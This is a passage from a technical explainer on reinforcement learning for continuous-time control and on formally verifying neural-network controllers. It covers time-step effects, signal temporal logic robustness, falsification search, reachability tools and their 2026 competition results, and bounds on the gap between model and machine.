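The last column of the table shows that the difference divided by δ settles at about 1.43 instead of vanishing. The remedy, which goes back to work by Leemon Baird in the 1990s, is to learn this rescaled difference. Tallec and colleagues train one network for V and another for the rescaled advantage A = (Q − V)/δ, and combine them as Q = V + δA. They force A to be zero for the policy's own action, because otherwise V and δA could shift by opposite amounts without changing Q.

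Learning rates also have to be proportional to δ, or the weights either stay where they started or can grow to infinity in an arbitrarily short time. The usual way to explore, which occasionally replaces an action with a random one, stops working when the step is very short. Suppose that one action in ten in the running example is random, with an average of zero. The random pushes cancel out, and the plant follows dx/dt = −1.7x instead of −2x, without visiting any new states. Tallec and colleagues use random disturbances that persist for a set time in seconds, however many steps that takes.

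The study compared its new method with DDPG, a standard relative of Q-learning for continuous actions, on five simulated tasks with five runs per setting. DDPG's discount had already been rescaled, so short-sightedness can't explain its results. As the step shrank, DDPG got worse on two tasks with running robots, and its learning became more erratic on a pendulum. The new method did reasonably well at every step length on three of the five tasks. The cart-pole results were too noisy to interpret, and the new method's performance on one of the running robots may still have depended on step length. The study didn't test some widely used algorithms, such as PPO, that learn only from the current policy's own runs and may not have this problem.

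Doya's continuous-time equations avoid the vanishing difference in another way. The best policy there satisfies

V(x)/τ = max [ r(x, u) + (∂V/∂x) f(x, u) ]

where the maximum is over all actions u. The bracket is a rate, so it has no δ to shrink with. For the running example with the usual policy, V(x) = −x²/4.2. At x = 1 the bracket is −0.05 for the action −3 and −1.48 for the action 0, which differ by the same 1.43.

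Doya tested the approach on a pendulum whose motor is too weak to lift it directly, with the height of the tip as the reward. A conventional discrete method needed several times as many trials as a continuous-time one to learn to swing the pendulum up. The best policy also depended on the reward. It is smooth when large torques are penalized and becomes bang-bang as that penalty goes to zero.

### What recent work adds

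Keeping the horizon fixed in seconds creates another difficulty, because γ then approaches 1 as the step shrinks. Standard Q-learning converges because each update of the whole table of values multiplies the largest error by at most γ. Halving the error takes up to 69 updates with γ = 0.99 and up to 346 with γ = 0.998. *PhiBE-Q-Learning* (2026) points out that this would in principle break the convergence guarantee as the step approaches zero, but shows that the motion of a continuous plant is regular enough to give bounds that hold for every step length.

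*A Model-Free Continuous-Time RL Algorithm* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) needs only one network-like function, where Tallec and colleagues need two. The part of this function that depends on the action doesn't shrink with δ. The algorithm learns from a fixed batch of n recorded steps of a plant with random disturbances, and the paper proves an upper bound on how far the resulting policy falls short of the best one.

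One part of that limit falls in proportion to δ, because a short step is a better approximation to continuous time. The other part grows. In a step of length δ, the controlled motion is proportional to δ but the random motion is proportional to √δ. To estimate a rate of change one divides by δ, which leaves noise proportional to 1/√δ. For short steps the statistical error in their bound is roughly proportional to

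1/√(nδ)

so cutting the step to a quarter doubles the error unless the batch is four times as large. A finer time step can therefore lead to a worse policy. But nδ is the total time that the recordings cover, so the extra error comes from having fewer seconds of data. Recording the same number of hours at a finer step leaves this part of the bound almost unchanged. The theorem also assumes strong discounting and a best action that varies smoothly with the state, which excludes bang-bang policies.

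Blanchet, Hao and Xu (2026), in *Frequency-Uniform Log-Regret Reinforcement Learning for Diffusions*, study how much return a learner loses while learning. If δ is the time between decisions, a run of fixed duration T contains T/δ decisions, and standard bounds on the total loss can get worse as that number grows. Under certain smoothness and stability conditions, they prove a bound that grows only with the logarithm of the number of runs and doesn't depend on δ. They measure the loss against the best policy for the Euler model, so a learner could have a small loss and still control the real plant badly if δ is too long for Euler's method.

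Many engineers take a simpler approach and let the network act less often. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer for Muscle-Actuated Robots via Generalized Actuator Networks* (2026), the simulator runs at 500 Hz but the network chooses an action only every fifth step, because this made learning more efficient and robust. With fewer decisions per run, it is easier to work out which ones led to the reward.

Less frequent decisions can also reduce performance. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning and Optimal Control via Feasible Action Mapping* (2026) compares decisions at 31.25 Hz and 7.8 Hz. The paper's own controller kept most of its performance at the lower rate, but the competing controllers lost considerably more.

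A change of coordinates sometimes relieves the conflict. Holme, Rabault and colleagues (2026), in *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control of Rotating Detonation Engine*, control a simulated rocket engine in which detonation waves travel around a ring. The wave pattern can take roughly 25 times as long to change as a wave takes to circle the ring. In a frame that rotates with the waves, the pattern is nearly stationary, so the network can act slowly and still influence individual waves. Controllers learned more reliably in this frame and worked over a wider range of action periods.

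These results bear on safety only indirectly. They mean that the best time step for learning may be longer than the best one for control, and a longer step gives the plant more time to overshoot or cross a hazard before the next decision.

### Requirements on traces

A trace meets a safety requirement if none of its states is in the unsafe set, and a reach requirement if at least one state is in a goal set. To meet a reach-avoid requirement, the trace must reach the goal set without first entering the unsafe set, so a robot that never moves fails. Tian and colleagues use a reach-avoid task for their two-variable plant.

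A single bad state proves that a safety requirement has failed, whatever happens later in the run. A finite trace cannot prove that a reach requirement without a deadline has failed, because the plant might still arrive after the recording stops. If the requirement has a deadline, a finite trace can show that it has failed.

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a language for writing such requirements precisely. Its basic statements compare a function of the state with a constant, such as x < 1.5. "Not", "and" and "or" combine them, and the operators "always", "eventually" and "until" say when they have to hold. The competition's requirement for the pendulum reads

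always[0.5, 1] (0 ≤ θ and θ ≤ 1)

with the times in seconds. A reach-avoid requirement has the form "safe until goal".

### Robustness, the margin of a trace

A trace either satisfies an STL formula or it doesn't, but one can also calculate by how much. This number is the robustness of the trace. It is positive if the trace meets the requirement with room to spare and negative if it violates it. The rules build it up from the basic statements:

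| Formula | Robustness |
|---|---|
| f(s) < c | c − f(s) |
| not φ | minus the robustness of φ |
| φ and ψ | the smaller of the two |
| φ or ψ | the larger of the two |
| always φ | the smallest value of φ in the time interval |
| eventually φ | the largest value of φ in the time interval |

*Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives a two-point example. A variable *a* has to stay below 1.0 for one second, but in the trace it is 0.5 at the start and 1.2 at the end. The margins are 0.5 and −0.2, and the robustness is the smaller of the two, −0.2.

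The trace of the running example, with δ = 0.5, has four states in the first 1.5 seconds. Suppose |x| must always stay below 1.5 and eventually fall below 0.05.

| Time (s) | x | Safety margin, 1.5 − \|x\| | Goal margin, 0.05 − \|x\| |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.95 |
| 0.5 | −0.297 | 1.203 | −0.247 |
| 1.0 | 0.088 | 1.412 | −0.038 |
| 1.5 | −0.026 | 1.474 | 0.024 |

The robustness of the safety requirement is the smallest number in its column, 0.5, and the robustness of the goal is the largest number in its column, 0.024. The robustness of the two requirements combined is the smaller of these values, 0.024, so the trace narrowly passes. If the same network acts every 0.65 seconds, the last state recorded before the deadline is 0.691. The safety margin is still 0.5, but the combined robustness falls to −0.641, so the trace fails.

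Elimelech and colleagues describe robustness as the radius of a tube around the trajectory, such that any disturbed trajectory that stays inside the tube also meets the requirement. A trace contains only samples, so its robustness covers the motion between them only if the margin is large enough. For example, when robustness measures distance, a margin greater than vδ/2 is enough, where v is the top speed and δ is the time between samples.

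A return adds up the rewards over a run, so a hundred good steps can outweigh two bad ones. The robustness of a safety requirement depends only on the worst moment, so good steps can't make up for a violation. But robustness doesn't measure how long the violation lasts, so a robot that touches a hazard once can score the same as one that stays in it.

Robustness values also depend on units. Shi and colleagues mention a car whose heading must stay within 90 degrees and whose distance from the centre line must stay below 2 metres. At 80 degrees and 1.9 metres, the margins are 10 and 0.1. The combined robustness under "and" is the smaller margin, 0.1, so it does not reflect the heading, even though the car is almost at right angles to the road. Dividing each margin by its limit gives 0.11 and 0.05, which are easier to compare, but somebody has to choose the scale.

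### Searching for a violation

Falsification turns robustness into a search. The aim is to find a starting state, a disturbance or an environment for which the robustness is negative. The search doesn't need the network's weights or the plant's equations, because it only runs the system and looks at the result. Shi and colleagues use a version of simulated annealing:

1. Pick a random input, run the system and compute the robustness of the trace. If it is negative, stop, because this input is a counterexample.
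2. Change the input slightly and run the system again. If the robustness is now negative, stop.
3. If the robustness went down, continue from the new input. If it went up by Δ, continue from the new input only with probability e^{−Δ/T}, and otherwise keep the old one.
4. Lower T, the "temperature", and go back to the second step. After a set number of rounds, start again from a new random input, until the budget runs out.

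The third step lets the search escape a local minimum. If a change raises the robustness by 0.1, the search accepts it 37 percent of the time at a temperature of 0.1, but less than 1 percent of the time at a temperature of 0.02. As the temperature falls, the search therefore accepts fewer increases in robustness and mostly moves to lower values.

Each trial needs a full simulation, and the network must compute an action at every step. Shi and colleagues cite earlier neural-network controllers that took 4 to 50 times as long to run as simple linear controllers. Their tool, Synthify, first builds a small program of one or a few linear controllers that imitates the network, then runs the search on that program. An input that makes the program fail is only a candidate until the real network fails on it too.

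Synthify also handles requirements with several parts by working on one part at a time. It usually picks the most promising part, but sometimes picks one at random. If the car's distance limit is easy to break, an ordinary search will find that violation again and again and never test the heading.

Shi and colleagues compared Synthify with PSY-TaLiRo, an established falsification tool, on eight systems with controllers trained by reinforcement learning. With the same number of trials, Synthify's success rate was 83.5 percent higher on average. It found a single violation 12.8 times as fast, and the violations it found covered 137.7 percent more of the separate requirements. These figures compare two search tools and don't measure how often the controllers would fail in ordinary use. The violations show that controllers trained for a high return could still break the requirements.

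According to the review by Elimelech and colleagues, Bayesian optimisation, another search method, learns a model of how the input affects robustness and uses it to choose the next trial. Its performance can drop sharply, however, when the requirement has many parts. Planning methods grow a tree of partial runs and add a disturbance at each branch. They work for safety requirements, which can fail at any point along a branch, but are poorly suited to requirements that a run satisfies only at the end.

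Elimelech and colleagues' method changes the surroundings a little at a time, for example by moving an obstacle, and re-simulates only the part of the run that the change affects. In their tests on an obstacle-avoiding car, it needed fewer trials than sampling complete inputs one after another.

A search that finds no violation is hard to interpret. On the sampled pendulum, which three tools proved safe, a search would find none however long it ran. A search would also find none in an unsafe system if the violations were in a region too small for it to hit.

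## What can be proved under each model

A search for violations tries one starting state at a time, but a starting set contains infinitely many. Running more simulations helps less than one might hope. Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, asked how many random runs it takes to reconstruct, to within a distance r, the set of states that a system can be in after T seconds. For the hardest systems in the class they study, no method can do this reliably with fewer than

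½ (R e^{LT} / 2r)ⁿ ln(1/(2p))

runs. Here n is the number of state variables, L is the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics, R is the radius of a ball with the same volume as the starting set, and p is the accepted chance of failure. With R = 10r, LT = 1 and p = 0.05, this comes to about 210 runs for two state variables, 7 million for six and 46 trillion for twelve. The bound applies to independent random runs. Choosing the starting states more cleverly saved runs in Liu and colleagues' experiments, but the cost still rose steeply with n.

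Reachability analysis moves the whole set through the loop at once. It can rarely compute the reachable set exactly, so it computes an over-approximation.

### The algorithm

For the sample-and-hold model, each control step has four stages:

1. Start with a set X_k that contains every state the plant can be in at decision k.
2. Compute a set U_k that contains the network's output for every state in X_k.
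3. Compute a set that contains every state the plant can pass through in the next δ seconds if it receives any constant action from U_k. Check that this set does not overlap the unsafe set.
4. Compute where the plant can be at the end of the δ seconds. This is X_{k+1}, and the next step starts from it.

One example is the tool DiffReach, which *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* introduced in May 2026. DiffReach uses CROWN for the second stage. CROWN computes linear bounds by working backwards through the network's layers. DiffReach forces the upper and lower bounds to have the same slope, so the output is a linear function plus an interval, the same form it uses to store the state.

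For the third stage, DiffReach holds the action constant and computes the motion by Picard iteration. This method starts with a guessed trajectory, substitutes it into the right-hand side of the differential equation, integrates, and uses the result as the next guess. In the running example from x = 1, the action is −3, so dx/dt = x − 3. The guess x = 1 gives 1 − 2τ, where τ is the time since the decision, and the next iteration gives 1 − 2τ − τ².

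Stopping there leaves an error that needs guaranteed bounds. Suppose the tool first tries an error interval of −0.1 to 0 for the whole half-second. Another round, applied to the polynomial plus this interval, gives the same polynomial with an error between −0.092 and 0. The new interval lies inside the first, which proves that the first contains the true error. If the new interval had extended outside the first, the tool would have tried a larger one. Further rounds raise the lower bound towards −0.083, while the true error at the end of the step is −0.047. DiffReach also divides each control interval into short pieces and repeats the procedure for each, because the main error term, τ³/3, is much smaller over a short piece.

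With a discrete-time model, there is no third stage, and the tool only has to enclose the map F. This is simpler and faster, but the result covers only the decision moments. With continuous feedback, no action is held constant, so the tool has to bound the network's output at every instant as it tracks the plant's state.

### How a stable loop produces a growing set

Suppose x in the running example starts between 0.9 and 1.1, with δ = 0.5. The network's output u lies between −3.3 and −2.7, and the next state is 1.649x + 0.649u. A tool that stores only these two ranges has to allow for x = 0.9 with u = −3.3, which gives −0.657, and x = 1.1 with u = −2.7, which gives 0.062. It therefore computes [−0.657, 0.062] as the range of the next state.

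Neither combination can occur, because the network outputs −2.7 at 0.9 and −3.3 at 1.1. The true set is [−0.327, −0.268], about a twelfth as wide.

In the real loop, the action works against the plant's own growth, so the two effects subtract and the width changes by a factor of e^δ − 3(e^δ − 1), ignoring the sign. If the tool treats state and action as independent, the effects add up, and the width grows at every step by a factor of

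e^δ + 3(e^δ − 1) = 4e^δ − 3

The table shows what this does to the width over one second.

| Time step | Computed width after 1 s, relative to the start | True width after 1 s, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 12.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 s | 33.5 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 s | 51.5 | 0.13 |
| Continuous feedback | 54.6 | 0.14 |

Faster control is therefore harder to verify by this method, even though the loop is stable in every row. The taxiing study also lost precision at high control frequencies, but the cause there was rounding to grid cells.

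If every state with |x| ≥ 1.5 is unsafe, the proof at δ = 0.5 fails within 1.5 seconds. The computed set grows from [−1.20, 1.38] after one second to [−4.67, 4.62] after 1.5 seconds, although the true state is by then within 0.03 of zero.

Cutting the starting set into pieces helps because each piece starts out narrower, but each still grows by the same factor. It would take about 2,200 pieces to keep every computed piece, after three seconds, no wider than the whole starting set. With several state variables, one may have to cut along each of them.

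### Keeping the link between state and action

A better remedy is to write the state and the action in terms of the same unknown. Let z be any number between −1 and 1, and write the state as x = 1 + 0.1z. The action is then −3 − 0.3z, and the next state is

1.649 (1 + 0.1z) + 0.649 (−3 − 0.3z) = −0.297 − 0.030z

The two terms in z partly cancel, as they do in the real loop, and the result is exactly the true set.

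A set of this form, a centre plus fixed multiples of several such unknowns, is a zonotope. In two dimensions it is a polygon whose opposite sides are parallel. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, which also allow powers and products of the unknowns. For example, the points (z, z²) form a curve that an ordinary zonotope can enclose but not represent exactly. The polynomial part of a Taylor model keeps the link in the same way.

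The link is exact here because the network is linear between 0.9 and 1.1. Suppose instead that x lies between −1 and 1, so that both neurons have their kink inside the range. The closest pair of parallel lines around ReLU(v) on this range is 0.5v and 0.5v + 0.5. Combining these bounds for the two neurons gives

−3x − 1.5 ≤ π(x) ≤ −3x + 1.5

The slope is right, but the calculation does not account for the two neurons' errors cancelling, so the bounds allow for a nonexistent error of 1.5. After one step the computed set is [−1.27, 1.27], while the true set is [−0.30, 0.30]. If the tool splits the range at zero, neither half has a kink in its interior and both results are exact. Splitting therefore helps both by making the sets smaller and by removing kinks.

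The interval part of a Taylor model does not record how its errors relate to other quantities. In the running example, an error in this interval grows by up to 4e^δ − 3 per step, as the plain ranges did, unless the tool turns it into a new unknown. DiffReach and older Taylor-model tools regularly rewrite their sets to limit this growth.

*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* criticises earlier combinations of CROWN and Taylor models, including CROWN-Reach, for converting the state set to a box before bounding the network. The practical difference may be smaller than this suggests, since CROWN-Reach's developers say their tool combines the network's linear bounds with the Taylor models symbolically. This keeps the slope of the linear bounds, although the bounds have to hold over a box larger than the state set.

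### Why some answers are "unknown"

No refinement can settle every case because, as Tian and colleagues point out, the general reachability problem is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can give the right answer for every system. Their argument uses two-counter machines, which are programs with two whole-number counters that can only add one, subtract one and check whether a counter is zero. These machines can imitate any computer, so no algorithm can tell for all of them whether they ever stop.

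No algorithm can always decide whether a sample-and-hold loop with a ReLU controller is safe, because such a loop can imitate a two-counter machine. For example, let the plant be dx/dt = u with a time step of one second, and store a counter c as x = 2^{−c}. The action −x/2 halves x, which adds one to the counter, and the action x doubles it, which subtracts one. Further state variables can hold the second counter and the current line of the program, and a ReLU network can compute the actions. If the unsafe states are those in which the program has reached the line where it stops, the loop is safe exactly when the program never stops, and no algorithm can decide that for every program.

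This argument needs unlimited time and perfectly exact numbers, and it does not prevent anyone from proving a particular loop safe.

Tools therefore return one of three results. "Verified" means the computed set meets the requirement, so the true set, which lies inside it, does too. "Falsified" means the tool found an actual run that breaks the requirement. CORA looks for such a run by random simulation and then confirms it with reachability analysis, because ordinary simulation has numerical errors. "Unknown" means the tool found neither a proof nor a violating run. An overlap between the computed set and the unsafe set does not prove a violation, because the plant may be unable to reach any state in the overlap.

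An "unknown" result is little evidence that a system is unsafe. In the 2026 competition, CORA could not decide one of the double-pendulum problems, but two other tools proved it safe. CROWN-Reach took 67 seconds and split the starting set into 225 pieces, while JuliaReach took 14 minutes and used 72 pieces.

### Error growth in practice

Tian and colleagues measured how the error builds up in their two-variable example. They used Polar, a tool that encloses both the network and the plant with Taylor models, and compared its sets with 1,000 simulated runs. The sets became much too large at the third and fourth steps.

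| Interval part of the Taylor model | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Network | ±0.98 | ±4.47 |
| Plant | ±0.17 | ±0.46 |

In a single step, the network's error grew by a factor of 4.6 and the plant's by 2.7. Each error increases the other, because a larger state set makes the network harder to enclose and a wider range of actions enlarges the next state set. Tian and colleagues conclude that most of the excess comes from enclosing the network.

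The DiffReach paper measured the growth over longer runs of a simulated quadrotor with a neural-network controller. At the run length used in its main tests, the median ratio of the computed set's volume to that of a box around sampled runs was 1.9. For runs five times as long, the ratio was 18.6, and cutting the starting set into eight pieces reduced it to 6.2. These medians leave out the runs in which the computed set became infinitely large (42 percent without cutting and 24 percent with it), so they understate the typical growth.

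### Training the network on intervals

Tian and colleagues avoid having to enclose the network by changing it. They divide the state space into a grid of boxes and add a layer at the network's input that replaces each state with the edges of its box. With boxes 0.1 wide, the state (0.35, 0.25) becomes the four numbers 0.3, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.3. Every state in a box therefore gets the same action. The layer is present during training, so the network learns to control the plant despite the coarse input.

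The reachability algorithm cuts the current set along the grid and runs the network once per piece to get the exact action for that piece. It then encloses the plant's motion under that fixed action and merges neighbouring results to keep the number of pieces manageable. The size and type of the network hardly matter, because the algorithm uses only its outputs.

Suppose the controller in the running example outputs −3 times the midpoint of whichever 0.1-wide box contains x. The range [0.9, 1.1] covers two boxes, with actions of −2.85 and −3.15. After half a second they lead to [−0.365, −0.200] and [−0.395, −0.230], which together make [−0.395, −0.200]. This is much narrower than the [−0.657, 0.062] from independent ranges, but wider than the original loop's true set because the new controller is itself coarser. At x = 0 it outputs −0.15 or 0.15, depending on which box contains zero, so x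 never settles exactly. But once x is between −0.1 and 0.1 it stays there, and checking two boxes is enough to prove it.

Such a policy is discontinuous at the boundaries of the boxes, so it suits a sampled loop but not continuous-time feedback, which requires a Lipschitz policy.

Tian and colleagues tested their tool, BBReach, on seven tasks with four networks each. It verified all 28 cases, while Polar verified 24 and Verisig 2.0 verified 11. Verisig 2.0 does not support ReLU networks, which made up half of the cases, so it verified 11 of the 14 it could attempt. On one task with a tanh network of four layers and 200 neurons per layer, BBReach took 8 seconds on a single processor core, Polar 157 seconds and Verisig 2.0 about 24 minutes. On some small networks Polar was faster. (The largest speed-up over Polar in the paper, a factor of 182, compares BBReach on 20 cores with Polar on one.)

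BBReach analysed networks with the extra layer, which it needs, while the other two tools analysed networks without it. The comparison therefore supports training a controller with verification in mind, but BBReach can't verify a controller already trained in the usual way. The networks with the extra layer earned rewards comparable to those of the ordinary ones. The tasks had two to six state variables, and the number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of variables.

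DiffReach is a less restrictive version of the same idea. It leaves the network's structure unchanged and adds the size of the computed reachable sets to the training loss. In tests on a quadrotor and on a robot that pushes a T-shaped block, this produced much smaller sets and only slightly worse ordinary performance.

### Results of the 2026 competition

In the 2026 competition, four tools attempted 12 problems. The networks had at most five hidden layers and about a thousand neurons, and Sasaki and colleagues call them "fairly simple" compared with networks that tools can analyse in isolation. The next table counts the answers in their results, and the totals exceed 12 because some problems have several versions.

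| Tool | Verified | Falsified | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | 14 | 7 | 2 |
| CROWN-Reach | 14 | 7 | 1 |
| JuliaReach | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| immrax | 4 | 2 | 0 |

immrax's answers concern continuous feedback, which is why it disagreed with the others on the pendulum. At least one tool gave a definite answer to some version of ten of the problems. The two exceptions were spacecraft docking and the cart that balances a pole, which CORA verified only from a smaller starting set.

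The verdicts were essentially the same as in 2025, when Manzanas Lopez and colleagues reported on five tools and the same problems. Most of the progress was in speed. JuliaReach, for example, took 40 minutes for the double pendulum in 2025 and 14 minutes in 2026.

The following cases show where the difficulties lie. A dash means that the tool has no result in the report.

| Problem and time step | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | immrax |
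|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole, 0.02 s | verified from a smaller starting set, 227 s | unknown, 6.5 s | – | – |
| Quadrotor, 0.1 s | verified, 33 s | verified, 3,466 s | unknown, 9.5 s | – |
| Spacecraft docking, 1 s | unknown, 95 s | – | unknown, 7.5 s | – |
| Navigation, standard network, 0.2 s | verified, 412 s | verified, 135 s | could not verify | – |
| Navigation, robust network, 0.2 s | verified, 2.3 s | verified, 22 s | verified, 7.6 s | verified, 33 s |

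The cart has to bring the pole upright within eight seconds and keep it there for another two. At 0.02 seconds per step, this takes 500 decisions, ten times as many as any other problem in the competition. The final position, angle and angular velocity also have to be within 0.001 of zero, which leaves almost no room for excess. CORA's proof covers starting ranges 40 percent as wide as the required ones. With four state variables, that is about 2.6 percent of the starting set's volume. (CROWN-Reach's result appears under the name "Balancing", which is apparently the same problem.)

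The quadrotor has 12 state variables and must reach a given height and stay close to it. CROWN-Reach split the starting set into 1,024 pieces and took almost an hour, while CORA took half a minute. JuliaReach proved this only after shrinking the ranges of the six uncertain starting variables to a hundredth of their width, although its simulations suggested that the controller works.

Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty of the docking problem to the spacecraft's nonlinear speed limit, which depends on its distance from the target. The starting set also seems to contribute. In its worst corner, the spacecraft is about 99 metres from the target and moves at 0.396 metres per second, where the limit is 0.403. A tool that overestimates the speed by two percent there can't prove that the spacecraft stays within the limit. JuliaReach completed the proof in seven seconds after halving the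 range of starting velocities, which leaves a margin of about 0.2 metres per second.

The navigation problem compares two networks of the same size in the same robot. One was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, and the other with sets of possible states at each update instead of single points. CORA verified the second network 181 times as fast as the first. CROWN-Reach verified it six times as fast and needed 25 pieces instead of 640. With only one network of each kind, the size of the effect is uncertain, but the difference can't come from the number of neurons or the robot.

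### What a proof covers

A proof from reachability analysis holds only for the model, initial states, time period and assumptions it used. Each can be narrower than a reader might expect from the word "verified".

A proof for one model of time may fail for another, as in the pendulum example. Proofs usually cover a short time. The quadrotor's proof ends after five seconds, and the docking requirement would cover only 40 seconds even if a tool could prove it. A proof extends to unlimited time if the states reachable at some later decision all lie inside the starting set, because the same steps then repeat. In the running example with δ = 0.5, the starting set [−1, 1] leads to [−0.30, 0.30], so the proof holds for unlimited time. Barrier certificates can also cover unlimited time.

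The assumptions behind a proof can be easy to miss. In one competition problem, a simple car's acceleration contains an unknown error of up to 0.0001. JuliaReach treats this error as an unknown constant, so its proof doesn't cover every case if the error can change during the run, as it would with a gust of wind. The VerticalCAS proofs cover only the two fixed pilots, although the original problem allows the pilot any sequence of choices.

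### Measuring the gap between model and machine

A proof applies to a real machine only as far as the machine behaves like the model. If an unknown disturbance w, never larger than W, stands for the difference, the running example becomes

dx/dt = x + u + w

With δ = 0.5, a disturbance that never exceeds W shifts the next state by at most 0.649W. Each step also shrinks the old deviation to 0.297 of its size, so the state ends up within 0.649W / (1 − 0.297), or 0.92W, of zero. For W = 0.1, this bound is 0.092, so the proof of safety with |x| < 1.5 still holds by a wide margin.

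A model can instead treat an unknown constant in the plant, such as a mass, as an extra state variable whose rate of change is zero. If the growth rate in the running example is between 0.8 and 1.2 instead of exactly 1, each step multiplies the state by a factor between −0.353 and −0.233, so the loop remains stable. This gives a tighter result than treating the constant as a general disturbance, because the unknown value is the same at every step.

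Narendra and colleagues took their limit on the disturbance from recorded errors. Engineers can measure such errors by using the model to predict each next state from the measured state and the action, then comparing the prediction with the measured next state. In the running example, a constant disturbance of 0.1 would produce a difference of 0.065 after half a second. But the effects of a disturbance that changes direction can cancel out by the next sample, so small differences at the decision moments don't guarantee that w was small in between. Recording the state more often than the controller acts reduces this problem.

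The largest difference in the recordings is also not a limit on future differences. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* states that its guarantees hold for the learned model of the plant, and suggests conformal prediction as a way to add calibrated error limits. In a simple version, one records 99 runs and sorts the largest prediction errors from each run by size. The largest error in a new run under the same conditions then exceeds the 95th smallest of these with a probability of at most 5 percent. If the proof allows for errors up to that size, a new run is safe with a probability of at least 95 percent.

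"Under the same conditions" is hard to satisfy because a new controller takes the machine to states that the old recordings may not contain, and a worn motor or a heavier load also changes the errors. The calibration runs therefore have to use the controller being verified, which means operating it before the proof is complete.

A learned plant model raises a further problem when training rewards small reachable sets. A smaller set may mean that the controller has made the real loop more predictable, but it can also mean that the plant model underestimates how far neighbouring states spread. DiffReach checked for this by comparing the computed sets with samples from the true simulated dynamics, and found that they matched closely. It also tested its planner on a real robot arm at about 10 Hz, but that test was only qualitative and did not measure how often the real block left the predicted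 sets.

The comparison between model and machine can continue during operation. If the running example starts a step at x = 1 and W is 0.1, the next measured state should lie between −0.362 and −0.232, apart from sensor error. If the reading is −0.45, some assumption has failed and the proof no longer applies. A backup controller can then take over, but it must be able to keep the plant safe starting from the state in which the mismatch was detected.
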